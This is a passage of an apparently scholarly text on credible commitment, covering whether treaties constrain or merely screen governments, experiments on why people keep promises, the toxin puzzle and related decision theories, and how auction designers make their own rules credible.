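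Jana von Stein re-examined the same case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She argued that governments that accept Article VIII may differ from the rest in ways researchers can't observe, such as how determined they are to keep their economies open, and that these differences may also explain why they comply. When she modelled acceptance and later compliance together, allowing the same unobserved factors to influence both, most of the commitment's apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

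An invented example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 50 willing governments would keep trade payments free 95 per cent of the time and 50 reluctant ones 40 per cent of the time. If 45 of the willing and 5 of the reluctant governments sign, the signatories comply 89.5 per cent of the time and the others 45.5 per cent. The gap of 44 percentage points appears even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

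Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can select willing governments and also constrain those that sign. If signing raises compliance among the five reluctant signatories in the example from 40 to 80 per cent, compliance among all signatories rises only from 89.5 to 93.5 per cent. Researchers could therefore easily miss a strong effect on the governments that need constraining.

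They also criticised von Stein's statistical method, which they thought relied on strong assumptions about the distribution of the unobserved factors. They instead matched governments that signed with similar ones that did not, and still found that the commitment made a difference. But matching can only balance characteristics that researchers have measured, and von Stein's objection was about unmeasured ones. Her method addresses that objection directly but depends more heavily on its assumptions. The exchange does not settle how much of the good record under Article VIII the promise itself produced.

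The answer may not matter to a trader who only wants to know whether payments will go through this year, because a signature is useful information even if it only identifies governments that were already willing to keep payments open. It matters a great deal to someone building a factory that will take 20 years to pay for itself. If the treaty only selected governments that wanted open payments when they signed, it doesn't protect the investor against a later government that wants to restrict them.

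## Being bound by character or by reasoning

A government that keeps a treaty may fear the consequences of breaking it, or may never have wanted to break it. But some people keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it, nobody would find out and they will never meet the other party again. If such people are common and an audience can recognise them, their pledges are credible without any of the penalties described so far.

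Psychologists and experimental economists attribute this to people's feelings about promises. Some philosophers go further and argue that even someone who feels no guilt and cares only about her own interests can have good reason to keep a pledge after it has become a burden.

### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students play a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If player A stays out, each gets $5. If A comes in, player B decides whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B chose not to roll or the die showed a one. B gains $4 by not rolling and faces no penalty, so a selfish B never rolls, and an A who foresees this stays out.

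In some sessions B could first write A a message. Across two versions of the game, 34 per cent of Bs rolled when they could not send messages and 57 per cent when they could. Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. The promises did more than identify people who would have rolled anyway, since the overall rate also rose.

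Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting other people down. Suppose B thinks that A puts the chance of a roll at τ. A then expects $10τ on average, but gets nothing if B doesn't roll. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, his guilt from not rolling is equivalent to losing $10γτ, and he rolls if this is more than the $4 he would gain by not rolling. With a γ of 0.5, B rolls only if he thinks A is more than 80 per cent confident that he will. A promise works by raising A's confidence, which makes B feel worse about disappointing her. As the theory predicts, Bs who rolled thought As expected more of them. In one version with messages, they guessed that As put the share of rollers at 73 per cent on average, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 45 per cent.

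Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that B's choice could cause these guesses rather than result from them, since someone who means to roll may assume that others expect it. People might also dislike breaking their word, whatever anybody expects. Promises and expectations had always occurred together, so he designed an experiment to separate them.

In Vanberg's experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs. The computer then picked one of each pair to make B's choice, with the same payoffs in euros. In half the pairs it also replaced the other person with someone from a different pair. Only the decider knew about the switch, and he or she could read the newcomer's earlier conversation. The decider therefore knew that a newcomer who had received a promise from somebody else was just as hopeful as the original partner.

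| Decider's own promise | Person now affected | Confidence the decider attributed to that person (0 to 1) | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| made | the person who received it | 0.80 | 73% |
| made | a newcomer with someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| made | a newcomer without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| not made | the original partner | 0.60 | 52% |

Deciders kept their own promises much more often than they honoured other people's, even though their estimates of their partners' confidence did not differ significantly between the two cases. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, the first two rows would be nearly the same. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word as such. He added that guilt may still move them, but that they feel it for breaking a promise and not merely for disappointing someone.

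Like Vanberg's switched deciders, a new government that inherits its predecessor's pledge faces people who are counting on a promise it didn't make. A laboratory game can't show how politicians behave, but if they behave like the students, a promise loses much of its force when the person who made it leaves office.

Not every promise has this effect. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate by ticking a ready-made statement, and they kept only a tenth of those promises. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) used a version of their earlier trust game in which B could send only a bare promise, and people behaved much as they did without messages.

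### Larger temptations

Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, tested whether people still keep a promise when breaking it pays more. They offered online workers a choice between 5 cents and 20 cents, but workers who wanted the 20 had to promise to give back 10 at the end. Others faced the same choice with every amount ten times larger. Workers could earn the most by promising and then keeping all the money, and the researchers told everyone that doing so would have no negative consequences. Among workers who had understood the task, 98 per cent kept the promise when it cost 10 cents and 89 per cent when it cost a dollar. In groups that had made no promise, 24 per cent gave back the 10 cents and 11 per cent gave back the dollar.

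A bare promise held very well here, so wording can't fully explain the failures in Charness's experiments. One difference is that these workers knew exactly what they would give up by keeping their promise and didn't have to worry that a partner might cheat them first. People are also less reliable outside such surveys. In *Promises on the go*, a pair of field experiments with German students at a cafeteria, 63 per cent of those who promised to return at least half of €4 did so, compared with 22 per cent of a group that had promised nothing.

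The best evidence for very large sums comes from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied 287 episodes. Two finalists talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpot averaged £13,416, so a finalist whose opponent split could gain about £6,700 on average by stealing.

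Finalists who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so than those who did not. But finalists split 73 per cent of the time for jackpots up to £500 and only about 45 per cent of the time for medium and large ones. Woike and Kanngiesser cite the study as evidence that the stakes don't affect promise-keeping. The study's regressions don't establish this, because they estimate one average effect of promising and don't test whether it shrinks as the jackpot grows. Van den Assem and colleagues caution that a promise may not cause the cooperation it predicts. Millions of viewers were also watching, so shame may have mattered as much as conscience. Stremitzer (2019) considers it unclear whether promises alone meaningfully commit people when the economic stakes are high.

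*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on what happens when people have an excuse. Paired participants could promise each other that they would try to choose £6 for each person over £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner. To get to choose, they had to finish a counting task before the computer cut them off. If they were cut off, the computer picked one of the two outcomes at random. Some participants had five minutes, far more than they needed, so a selfish outcome was obviously their own doing. For others the cut-off could come at any second, so a partner who got nothing couldn't tell whether the participant or the computer had made the choice.

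Promise-keeping was high when the cause of a breach was obvious, but a significant number of people broke their promises when they could blame the computer. Even then, people cooperated more than in groups without promises. Grubiak found no sign that participants delayed so that the computer would decide for them. He concludes that some people keep promises reluctantly, to avoid looking bad, while others want to keep them regardless.

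Earlier evidence suggested that appearances matter less. The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gave B an excuse, but most Bs kept their promises anyway. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of that experiment, intended to rule out concern about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Conscience therefore seems to be enough to make many people keep a promise when a few dollars are at stake, but nobody has shown that it is enough when the temptation is a year's salary.

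### A million dollars for an intention

The philosophical version leaves conscience out. Its standard test case is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire shows a woman a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, the money will be in her account tomorrow morning. She can then change her mind and keep the money. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a punishment for not drinking.

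It sounds like easy money, but Kavka thought she would have trouble earning it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The woman gets the million for intending to drink. Drinking earns her nothing.
2. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking can only make her ill.
3. She knows all this at midnight and expects to learn nothing new.
4. A rational person does what she has most reason to do when the time comes, so she won't drink.
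5. Nobody can intend to do something that she is sure she won't do.

A rational woman who thinks the offer through therefore can't form the intention. She doesn't get the million, although she would happily be ill for a day to get it. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, just as they can't believe something just because somebody will pay them to. An intention depends on reasons for doing the intended act, and she has reasons only for having the intention.

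An announcer who faces no penalty for breaking a pledge has the same problem as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle. The million dollars corresponds to the audience's reliance, drinking the toxin to keeping the pledge, and the scanner to an audience that can tell what the announcer will do. Kavka's result follows by backward induction, so a perceptive audience won't rely on her, even when both would gain if she made a pledge and kept it.

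### Gauthier and McClennen

David Gauthier rejected the fourth step. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he distinguished two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever benefits her most at the moment. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate too, and only if the joint result is reasonably fair and leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier argued that a person who could choose between these dispositions purely for her own gain would become a constrained maximiser, because people would let her into arrangements from which they exclude straightforward maximisers.

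His argument depends on how well people can read each other. Take Susan and Roberto's joint project, in which each can work hard or slack, and suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Compared with the 6 that everyone can get by slacking, a constrained maximiser gains 1 when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1 when someone fools her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 by fooling her. The constrained maximiser does better on average if

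*p*/2 − *q*/2 > 2(*q*/2),

which means that *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, cheats must fool them less than 30 per cent of the time. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, and cheats can succeed only about 8 per cent of the time.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave a different test for particular commitments. A person should carry out a commitment if making and keeping it will leave her better off than never making it would have. By this test, the woman in Kavka's story should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. She can therefore intend to drink it, and she gets the money.

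Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He called Strotz's consistent planning *sophisticated choice* and contrasted it with *resolute choice*, in which a person adopts the best plan and then follows it because she adopted it. In the inflation game, a sophisticated policymaker ends up with 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8. A resolute policymaker keeps inflation at zero and, if the public recognises its resolve, has no loss. It also doesn't have to set up a commitment device.

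McClennen traced the usual view to *separability*, the assumption that a person at any point in a plan should choose as if the decision began there. He saw no reason for her to accept this assumption if doing so leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than someone who rejects it.

### Reconsidering with the money in the bank

Critics reply that the woman's situation has changed by the afternoon. She keeps the million whether or not she drinks, and the drink will make her ill. Her earlier plan explains why she wanted to be someone who would drink, but she gains nothing by drinking now.

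Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he adapted a case from Schelling, in which a robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make his behaviour under its influence rational. By the same reasoning, Gauthier may have shown that people should want to be constrained maximisers without showing that each act of constraint is rational.

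Michael Bratman defended sticking to a plan against a passing temptation, but not drinking the toxin. A man who resolves to save and then spends the money early will regret it later, which gives him a reason to keep his resolution while the temptation lasts. The woman who takes the million and pours the toxin away will never regret it, so she has no such reason to drink. Bratman's view is therefore of limited help to an audience, because an announcer that has already benefited from being believed may never regret breaking its pledge.

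Gauthier's later test also lets people break a pledge sooner than their audience might like. In a bad year, the supplier loses 40 by holding its price and gains only 6 in extra business, which leaves it 34 worse off than if it had never made the pledge. The test therefore allows it to raise the price. Customers who understand this won't rely on the pledge in bad years, so for those years they have no more assurance than before it was made.

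### Acting on the policy chosen in advance

On a stricter view, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it knew which situation it would face. Always holding the price is profitable on average, so on this view the supplier should keep its pledge even in the bad year. Wei Dai proposed a general decision theory of this kind in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended a closely related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

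One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, adapted from Parfit, is a traveller dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If the traveller counts her death as a loss of $1 million, a traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1 per cent chance that the driver misjudges her, while one who wouldn't pay loses $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should pay even once she is safely in the city.

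The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 with a case in which following the policy is much worse than losing $1,000. An agent must choose between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill her, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is almost never wrong put the bomb in the left box after predicting that the agent would take the right one. People whose policy is to take the left box almost always find no bomb there and save $100, so functional decision theory recommends the left box, even to someone who can see the bomb. MacAskill thought this plainly wrong. Defenders reply that an agent who follows the theory would almost never face this situation, but one who does will still be killed.

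The policy view also works only if the agent's aims stay the same. If the price of copper has doubled, the supplier can still ask what it would have chosen in January. But if a new owner wants quick profits, the January policy served someone else's aims, and the view doesn't explain why the new owner should adopt them.

### What the audience has to see

Most audiences have neither a scanner, like Kavka's billionaire, nor the desert driver's excellent ability to spot liars. Van den Assem and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched clips from a Dutch show like *Golden Balls* and estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. Their estimates were only seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. This suggests that strangers predict cooperation much less accurately than Gauthier's argument requires, although friends and colleagues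 may do better. The finalists on *Golden Balls* were no more likely to split with an opponent who had promised to split, even though the promise was the best predictor of what that opponent would do.

People also underestimate how often others keep their promises. When Woike and Kanngiesser asked a separate group to guess how many workers had kept a written promise to repay 5 cents, the average guess was 58 per cent, but 95 per cent had kept it. An honest announcer can therefore fail to convince people who should have relied on the announcement.

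A sign of good character is useful only if people without that character find it hard to imitate. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt can help the people who feel them, partly because their outward signs are difficult to fake. Wording can also be a sign. *Malleable Lies*, another analysis of a high-stakes game show, finds that players were less likely to cooperate if their statements about cooperating were conditional or implied. People who plan to defect seem to prefer statements they can later interpret as true. An explicit, unconditional promise is informative as long as they dislike lying outright, but a practised liar can make one as easily as anyone else.

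The disposition to keep a pledge also has to last until the pledge falls due. Conscience may keep an owner to a pledge when the price of copper rises, but it doesn't pass to whoever buys the firm. A resolute planner may stay resolute and still drop a plan because she no longer values its purpose.

### Conscience as a penalty

The incentive view can accommodate conscience by adding a term to the follow-through condition. If breaking the pledge costs the announcer *c* in her own eyes, on top of any outside penalty *P*, she keeps it when

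*t*(*s*) ≤ *P* + *c*.

In Woike and Kanngiesser's experiment, most promisers evidently had a *c* of at least a dollar, and a minority had one between 10 cents and a dollar. Vanberg's results suggest that *c* is higher for a person's own promises than for inherited ones, and Grubiak's results suggest that a good excuse lowers it for some people. Conscience may also lead onlookers to punish people who break promises. Stremitzer asked participants to imagine that they saw someone break a promise and could punish that person at their own expense. The moral reasons that lead people to keep promises also made these participants more willing to punish.

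This concedes that the earlier calculations were wrong to assume that an announcement by itself adds no penalty, at least for people who feel bound by having spoken. The revised condition would also be untestable if we inferred a large *c* whenever someone kept a promise to their own disadvantage, because no behaviour could then count against the theory. We can test it only if we can estimate *c* from one set of choices and use it to predict others.

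But the rest of the incentive view still holds after adding *c*, because a large enough temptation outweighs a limited *c*. Suppose a supplier's owner would feel 15 worse for breaking her word, so *c* is 15, and the outside penalty is 30. The supplier holds its price when the temptation is 40, but raises it when the temptation is 500 or when she sells the business to someone who doesn't mind breaking the promise.

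Gauthier and McClennen would not accept this translation. Their agents keep their word because they reason differently about what to do, not because they have an extra dislike of breaking it. An audience could still treat a resolute announcer as one with a very large *c* for everything the announcer's plan covers. But the audience would have to know that the announcer reasons this way and will continue to do so after receiving the money, and people who only claim to reason this way are common.

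## Rule-makers who can depart from their own rules

An auctioneer who says that the highest bidder will win and pay the second-highest bid has made a pledge. Standard mechanism design examines whether the rules give bidders a reason to be honest, but assumes that the auctioneer will keep her pledge. Without that assumption, she has to meet the follow-through condition like any other announcer, and some well-known mechanisms fail because they require her to ignore an easy profit.

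An auctioneer can depart from her own rules secretly, by misreporting something only she has seen, or openly, by changing the terms once she knows how the bidding went.

### A second bid that nobody made

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays, so he does best to bid what the item is worth to him, whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism with this property *strategy-proof*.

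Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60, so the winner should pay 60. If the auctioneer tells him that the second bid was 95, she collects an extra 35. He can't tell that she invented the bid, and the loser learns only that he lost. A penalty for lying would do little to deter her, because almost nobody could catch her.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut dealer who ran an auction business with his wife. An elderly customer who trusted him had mailed in some high bids, and the dealer charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. His wife was upset when she found out. The paper also quotes a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctioneers were raising their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

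Bidders who expect this will stop bidding their true values, because the winner will pay roughly what he bid. If there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each does best to bid half his value. The auctioneer then earns about 33 on average, the same as in an honest second-price auction. But the bidders can no longer follow a simple rule, and have to guess how many rivals they have and how much those rivals would pay.

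### Departures with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who deals with each bidder separately by telephone. A bidder knows what the auctioneer told him, what he answered, whether he won and what he paid. His experience has an *innocent explanation* if an honest auctioneer could have produced it had the other bidders' values been different. A departure from the rules is *safe* if every bidder's experience always has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is *credible* if the auctioneer earns at least as much on average by following the rules as by any safe departure.

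In 1972, Hurwicz described cheating by participants as behaviour that would look legal if their preferences had been different. Akbarpour and Li adapted this test to the person in charge. The test also covers dishonesty during the process. For example, a broker who takes a 10 per cent commission and passes a seller's price on to a buyer can safely quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

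In a sealed first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid. The auctioneer can't charge him more, because he knows what he bid. She therefore earns most by selling to the highest bidder, as she promised, which makes the format credible. It is also essentially the only credible format in which each bidder acts just once and only the winner pays. If a bid could win at two different prices depending on the other bids, the auctioneer could always charge the higher one, so the price has to depend only on the winner's own bid. And if the rules gave the item to a lower bidder, she could sell it to the higher bidder and tell the other that he had lost.

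The first-price auction isn't strategy-proof, because a bidder who bids his full value gains nothing by winning. Under their assumptions, only the *ascending* or *English* auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is both credible and strategy-proof.

This works even by telephone, where the auctioneer can invent rivals as easily as before, because she now knows less when she has to decide. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100, as above, and one drops out at 60. The auctioneer knows that the other would pay more than 60, but not how much more. If she sells now, she gets 60. If she invents a rival and pushes the price to 70, the bidder stays in with probability 30/40, so she gets 52.5 on average. If she pushes it to 95, she gets about 12 on average. In the sealed auction, she could charge 95 without risk because she had already read the bid of 100.

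This depends on a sensible *reserve price*, the lowest price the auctioneer will accept. If the first bidder drops out at 20, holding out for 50 would bring in 31 on average instead of 20, so without a reserve the auctioneer would want to invent a rival bidder. With these values, the most profitable reserve is 50 if the item is worth nothing to her. Once she announces that reserve, she gains nothing by pushing the price above the point where the last rival drops out.

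*Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li 2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves the general result by contradiction. A bidder in an ascending auction does best to stay in until the price reaches his value, whatever the auctioneer pretends about the other bidders. If some safe departure from the rules earned the auctioneer more, she could announce it as the official rules, and the bidders would behave the same way. Those rules would earn more than the original auction. But the original was already the most profitable auction possible, so no such departure exists.

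These results assume that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, which has to satisfy a technical condition that evenly spread values meet. They also assume that only the winner pays, everyone knows the reserve, bidders don't share information with each other, and the auctioneer wants revenue and has to finish the auction she started. Akbarpour and Li relax some of these assumptions. For instance, if losers can also pay, the credible one-round formats include first-price auctions with an entry fee.

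The results also limit where the revelation principle applies, since it assumes a trustworthy operator. If the operator is untrustworthy, asking people to report everything they know can be the worst choice, because she learns exactly how much more she could have charged.

### A seller whose reserve nobody can check

In Akbarpour and Li's model, all the bidders know the right reserve price, so they would notice if the seller changed it. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives the seller a private cost, such as the value to her of keeping her house or an offer she has received elsewhere. The best reserve price depends on that cost, so bidders can't tell whether she has quoted the right one. She can therefore depart from her rules in new ways without being caught, so even the best first-price auction is not credible.

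In one example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. With a cost of 0, she should set a reserve of 1 and accept bids of 1 or 5/3. With a cost of 0.7, she should set a reserve of 2. Suppose her cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. If she follows the rules, she will get 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But she can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time he will pay 2, and otherwise she can sell to the first bidder for 5/3, so she gets 1.83 on average instead of 1.67. Neither bidder sees her do anything that an honest seller couldn't have done.

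When values and costs can fall anywhere in a range, a seller in the best first-price auction can almost always gain by changing the reserve she quotes to the last bidder. If an earlier bid has beaten the reserve, she gains by quoting him a higher one. If none has, she gains by quoting him a slightly lower one, because he doesn't know that he is her last chance and bids as if he had rivals. Bidders who anticipate these changes will bid less from the start, which leaves the seller worse off. Banchio and colleagues prove that no one-round mechanism is both credible and as profitable as possible in this setting.

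The ascending auction remains credible because the seller can return to the first bidder. Once that bidder has accepted a price, the seller does best by asking the second bidder to beat it and letting the two compete, which the rules already require. The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody claims the item, is credible in Akbarpour and Li's setting but may not be credible here, because the seller can offer the last bidder a lower reserve.

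| Most profitable version of each format | Each bidder acts once | Strategy-proof | Credible if everyone knows the reserve | Credible if the reserve depends on a private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sealed first-price | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dutch | no | no | yes | not always |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes | yes |

A seller who insists on a single round may not lose much profit. Her credible choice is a first-price auction with a public list of permitted bids, in which she can refuse to sell if the best bid is below her cost. Another of Banchio and colleagues' examples has two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a seller whose cost is 0 or 0.5. A well-chosen list gives her an average profit of about 0.263, compared with about 0.266 if bidders could trust her to set the right reserve for her cost. This is only one example,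 but it suggests that a credible mechanism can come close to the ideal one.

### Making departures visible

Banchio and colleagues describe several public institutions that restore the simpler formats. The seller can announce her reserve to everyone before she talks to any bidder, so that she can't quote different reserves to different people. She can also publicly set a single time for all bids, such as noon on Sunday. She can then still tell each bidder the reserve privately, but only before she has learned anything from the others. Or she can publish all the bids and the bidders' names afterwards, as the American and Canadian governments do in radio spectrum auctions. The winner of the second-price auction can then see that the second-highest bid was 60, which makes the auction credible provided that the auctioneer can't invent bidders as well as bids.

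Publicity has drawbacks. Losing bidders may not want competitors to know what they would have paid, and a seller may want to keep the sale itself secret. Auctioneers of art and wine usually conceal the winner's identity so that any bidder who has agreed with others not to compete can break that agreement without the others finding out. Publishing the winner's name would make the auctioneer's pledge more credible, but it would also make the bidders' illegal agreement more credible.

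Making departures visible helps only if the people who see them can act on them and want to. In the example above, suppose the seller has a cost of 0 and will announce her reserve publicly. Beforehand, she secretly offers the first bidder a deal. If he bids 1.48, she will announce a reserve of 2 and sell him the item privately if the other bidder doesn't meet it. If his value is 2, he expects to gain 0.26 this way instead of 0.25, and she expects 1.74 instead of 1.67. The first bidder has no reason to object to the departure, and the second bidder, who would object, doesn't know about it.

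Cryptography can let bidders check an auction themselves. In a *commitment scheme*, a bidder sends a coded message that reveals nothing about his bid, and can later open it to prove he hasn't changed the bid. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts from a simple design. In the first round, bidders send their coded bids to the auctioneer, who forwards them to everyone. In the second round, they open their bids, and she forwards those too. Everyone can then work out who won and at what price.

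The auctioneer can still submit fake bids, but she has to seal them before she sees the real ones. This isn't enough to stop her, because the rules treat an unopened bid as zero so that the auction still works if somebody's connection fails. Suppose she has sealed fake bids of 80, 95 and 110, then learns that the real bids are 100 and 60. She opens 80 and 95, leaves 110 sealed, and charges the winner 95.

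Ferreira and Weinberg propose that anyone who leaves a bid sealed should pay a fine, which goes to the winner. In this case she must leave one bid sealed to gain 35, so a fine above 35 would make the trick unprofitable. They prove that a large enough fine exists when very high values are sufficiently rare. When such values are somewhat more common, a fine can bring the gain from cheating as close to zero as the designer likes. But for some distributions in which such values are more common still, no fine is enough, even with a single bidder.

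This result doesn't contradict Akbarpour and Li's, because the design uses two rounds and assumes that the auctioneer can't break the code. The design is useful where an ascending auction would be too slow, as in online advertising, where auctions have to finish in the milliseconds before a page loads. Ferreira and Weinberg report that the desire for transparency led major advertising exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions, so they gave up strategy-proofness to get credibility. The two-round design would let them have both, provided they could collect the fines.

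### A reserve price and a second offer

A seller can also break her rules openly. Suppose she has one item that is worth nothing to her and one potential buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she sets a reserve of *r* and sticks to it, he buys with probability 1 − *r*, and she earns *r*(1 − *r*) on average. This average is highest, at 1/4, when *r* = 1/2.

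If the buyer doesn't buy, the seller still has the item and now believes that his value is below 1/2. Her best price is then 1/4, which he accepts half the time, so a second offer is worth 1/8 to her. Keeping her word is worth nothing, so her temptation to break it is 1/8.

A buyer who expects the second offer will wait for it. If his value is 0.6, he gains 0.1 by paying 1/2 now and 0.35 by paying 1/4 later. But if everyone waited, the seller would learn nothing about his value from the lack of a sale, and she would ask for 1/2 again. So only the buyers with the highest values will accept the first offer, and the rest will wait.

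Suppose the seller can make exactly two offers, and buyers with values above some cut-off *v* accept the first. If it fails, she knows that the value is below *v* and asks for *v*/2. A buyer right at the cut-off has to be indifferent between paying the first price *p* now and paying *v*/2 later. If both sides have a discount factor of *q*, this means that *v* − *p* = *q*(*v* − *v*/2), or

*p* = *v*(1 − *q*/2).

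When *q* is 0.9, *p* is 0.55*v*. If the seller announces a price of 1/2, only buyers with values above 0.91 accept it. She does slightly better with a price of 0.47, which buyers above 0.85 accept, followed by a price of 0.42. The table compares this with a seller who can make only one offer and with one who can go on making offers for ever. (The last two rows use the simplest equilibrium, in which her price depends only on what she has learned about the buyer.)

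| Offers the seller can make | First price | Buyers who accept it | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.50 | above 0.50 | 0.250 |
| two, *q* = 0.9 | 0.47 | above 0.85 | 0.233 |
| unlimited, *q* = 0.9 | 0.24 | above 0.76 | 0.120 |
| unlimited, *q* = 0.99 | 0.09 | above 0.91 | 0.045 |

The last row covers a seller who can make new offers in such quick succession that almost nothing is lost by waiting. She loses more than four-fifths of her revenue because she is free to cut the price. Economists call this the *Coase conjecture*, which holds that a seller who can't bind herself to a price has to sell at roughly the lowest value the buyer could place on the good.

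Competition between bidders limits the seller's loss, because they still push up the price. According to Vartiainen's *Auction Design without Commitment*, R. Preston McAfee and Daniel Vincent showed in 1997 that a seller who can quickly hold another auction after a failed one earns only what she would with a reserve price equal to her own value. With two bidders and values spread as before, this lowers her revenue from 0.417 to 0.333.

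Making this departure more visible wouldn't help, because the buyer already sees the second offer and is glad to get it. Nobody wants the announcer to keep her word when the time comes, as with a central bank's promise to keep interest rates low after a recovery. The reserve would be credible only if making a second offer cost the seller at least 1/8, or if something prevented her from making one.

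### Deciding what the rule-maker learns

The seller cuts her price because she has learned something about the buyer from the failed offer. Designers can therefore also make her rules more credible by controlling what she learns before she has to act.

Vartiainen considers a seller who can ignore the result of an auction and hold another, as often as she likes, until she hands over the item. An intermediary, such as an auction website, collects the bids and publishes some result. If the site publishes bids of 100 and 60, the seller will demand nearly 100. If it reveals only the winner and the second bid of 60, she knows that the winner would pay at least 60, but by the logic of the Coase conjecture she can't hold out for more. She therefore sells at 60, as the rules require. Vartiainen shows that, if the seller's choices depend only on her current beliefs about the bidders, she will carry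 out only an ascending auction or an equivalent. Many auction websites work this way, letting people enter a secret maximum bid and revealing only the second-highest.

Revealing some information can work better than hiding as much as possible. In the piano example from the first section, even the best mechanism sometimes ends without a sale although the buyer values the piano more than the seller does. If both of them know this, they will keep bargaining, and the mechanism breaks down. *Mechanism design without commitment* (Vartiainen, 2013), a preliminary paper, shows that the right amount of information can prevent this. After a failed sale, the two should think it possible that both values are high, that both are low, or that the buyer's is high and the seller's is low. They may then suspect that a worthwhile trade exists, but can't find a reliable way to carry it out.

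*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) gives a general method for designing rules when the rule-maker can commit only to those for the current period. The rule-maker deals repeatedly with one person who has private information, and can't promise what the next period's rules will be. This is a common situation. For example, a supplier can sign a contract for this year's price but can't stop itself from using what it learns this year to set next year's.

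The usual revelation principle fails when a designer can depart from his own rules. A designer who could bind himself permanently would ask people for the truth and promise not to use it against them. Without that promise, a customer that admits this year how badly it needs a part will face a higher price next year, so it has a reason to understate its need.

In Doval and Skreta's solution, the customer reports privately to the mechanism, which then produces an outcome for this period (such as a sale at a certain price) and a public message. The designer sees the outcome and the message but not the report. Doval and Skreta prove that the message can always be a belief, meaning the probabilities that the designer should now assign to the customer's possible types. Any outcome that the designer could reach in equilibrium with some other mechanism can also be reached with messages of this kind,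 with customers taking part and reporting truthfully. The designer thus chooses how much he will learn at the same time as he chooses prices and quantities.

That choice must satisfy several conditions. The customer must be willing to take part and to report truthfully, knowing how the designer will use the message later. The designer's possible later beliefs must average out to his initial one. If he initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the customer's need is great, the mechanism can leave him at 80 per cent half the time and 20 per cent the other half, but it can't leave him at 80 per cent sometimes and 60 per cent otherwise. The rules he sets next period must also be the ones he will prefer given his beliefs at that point.

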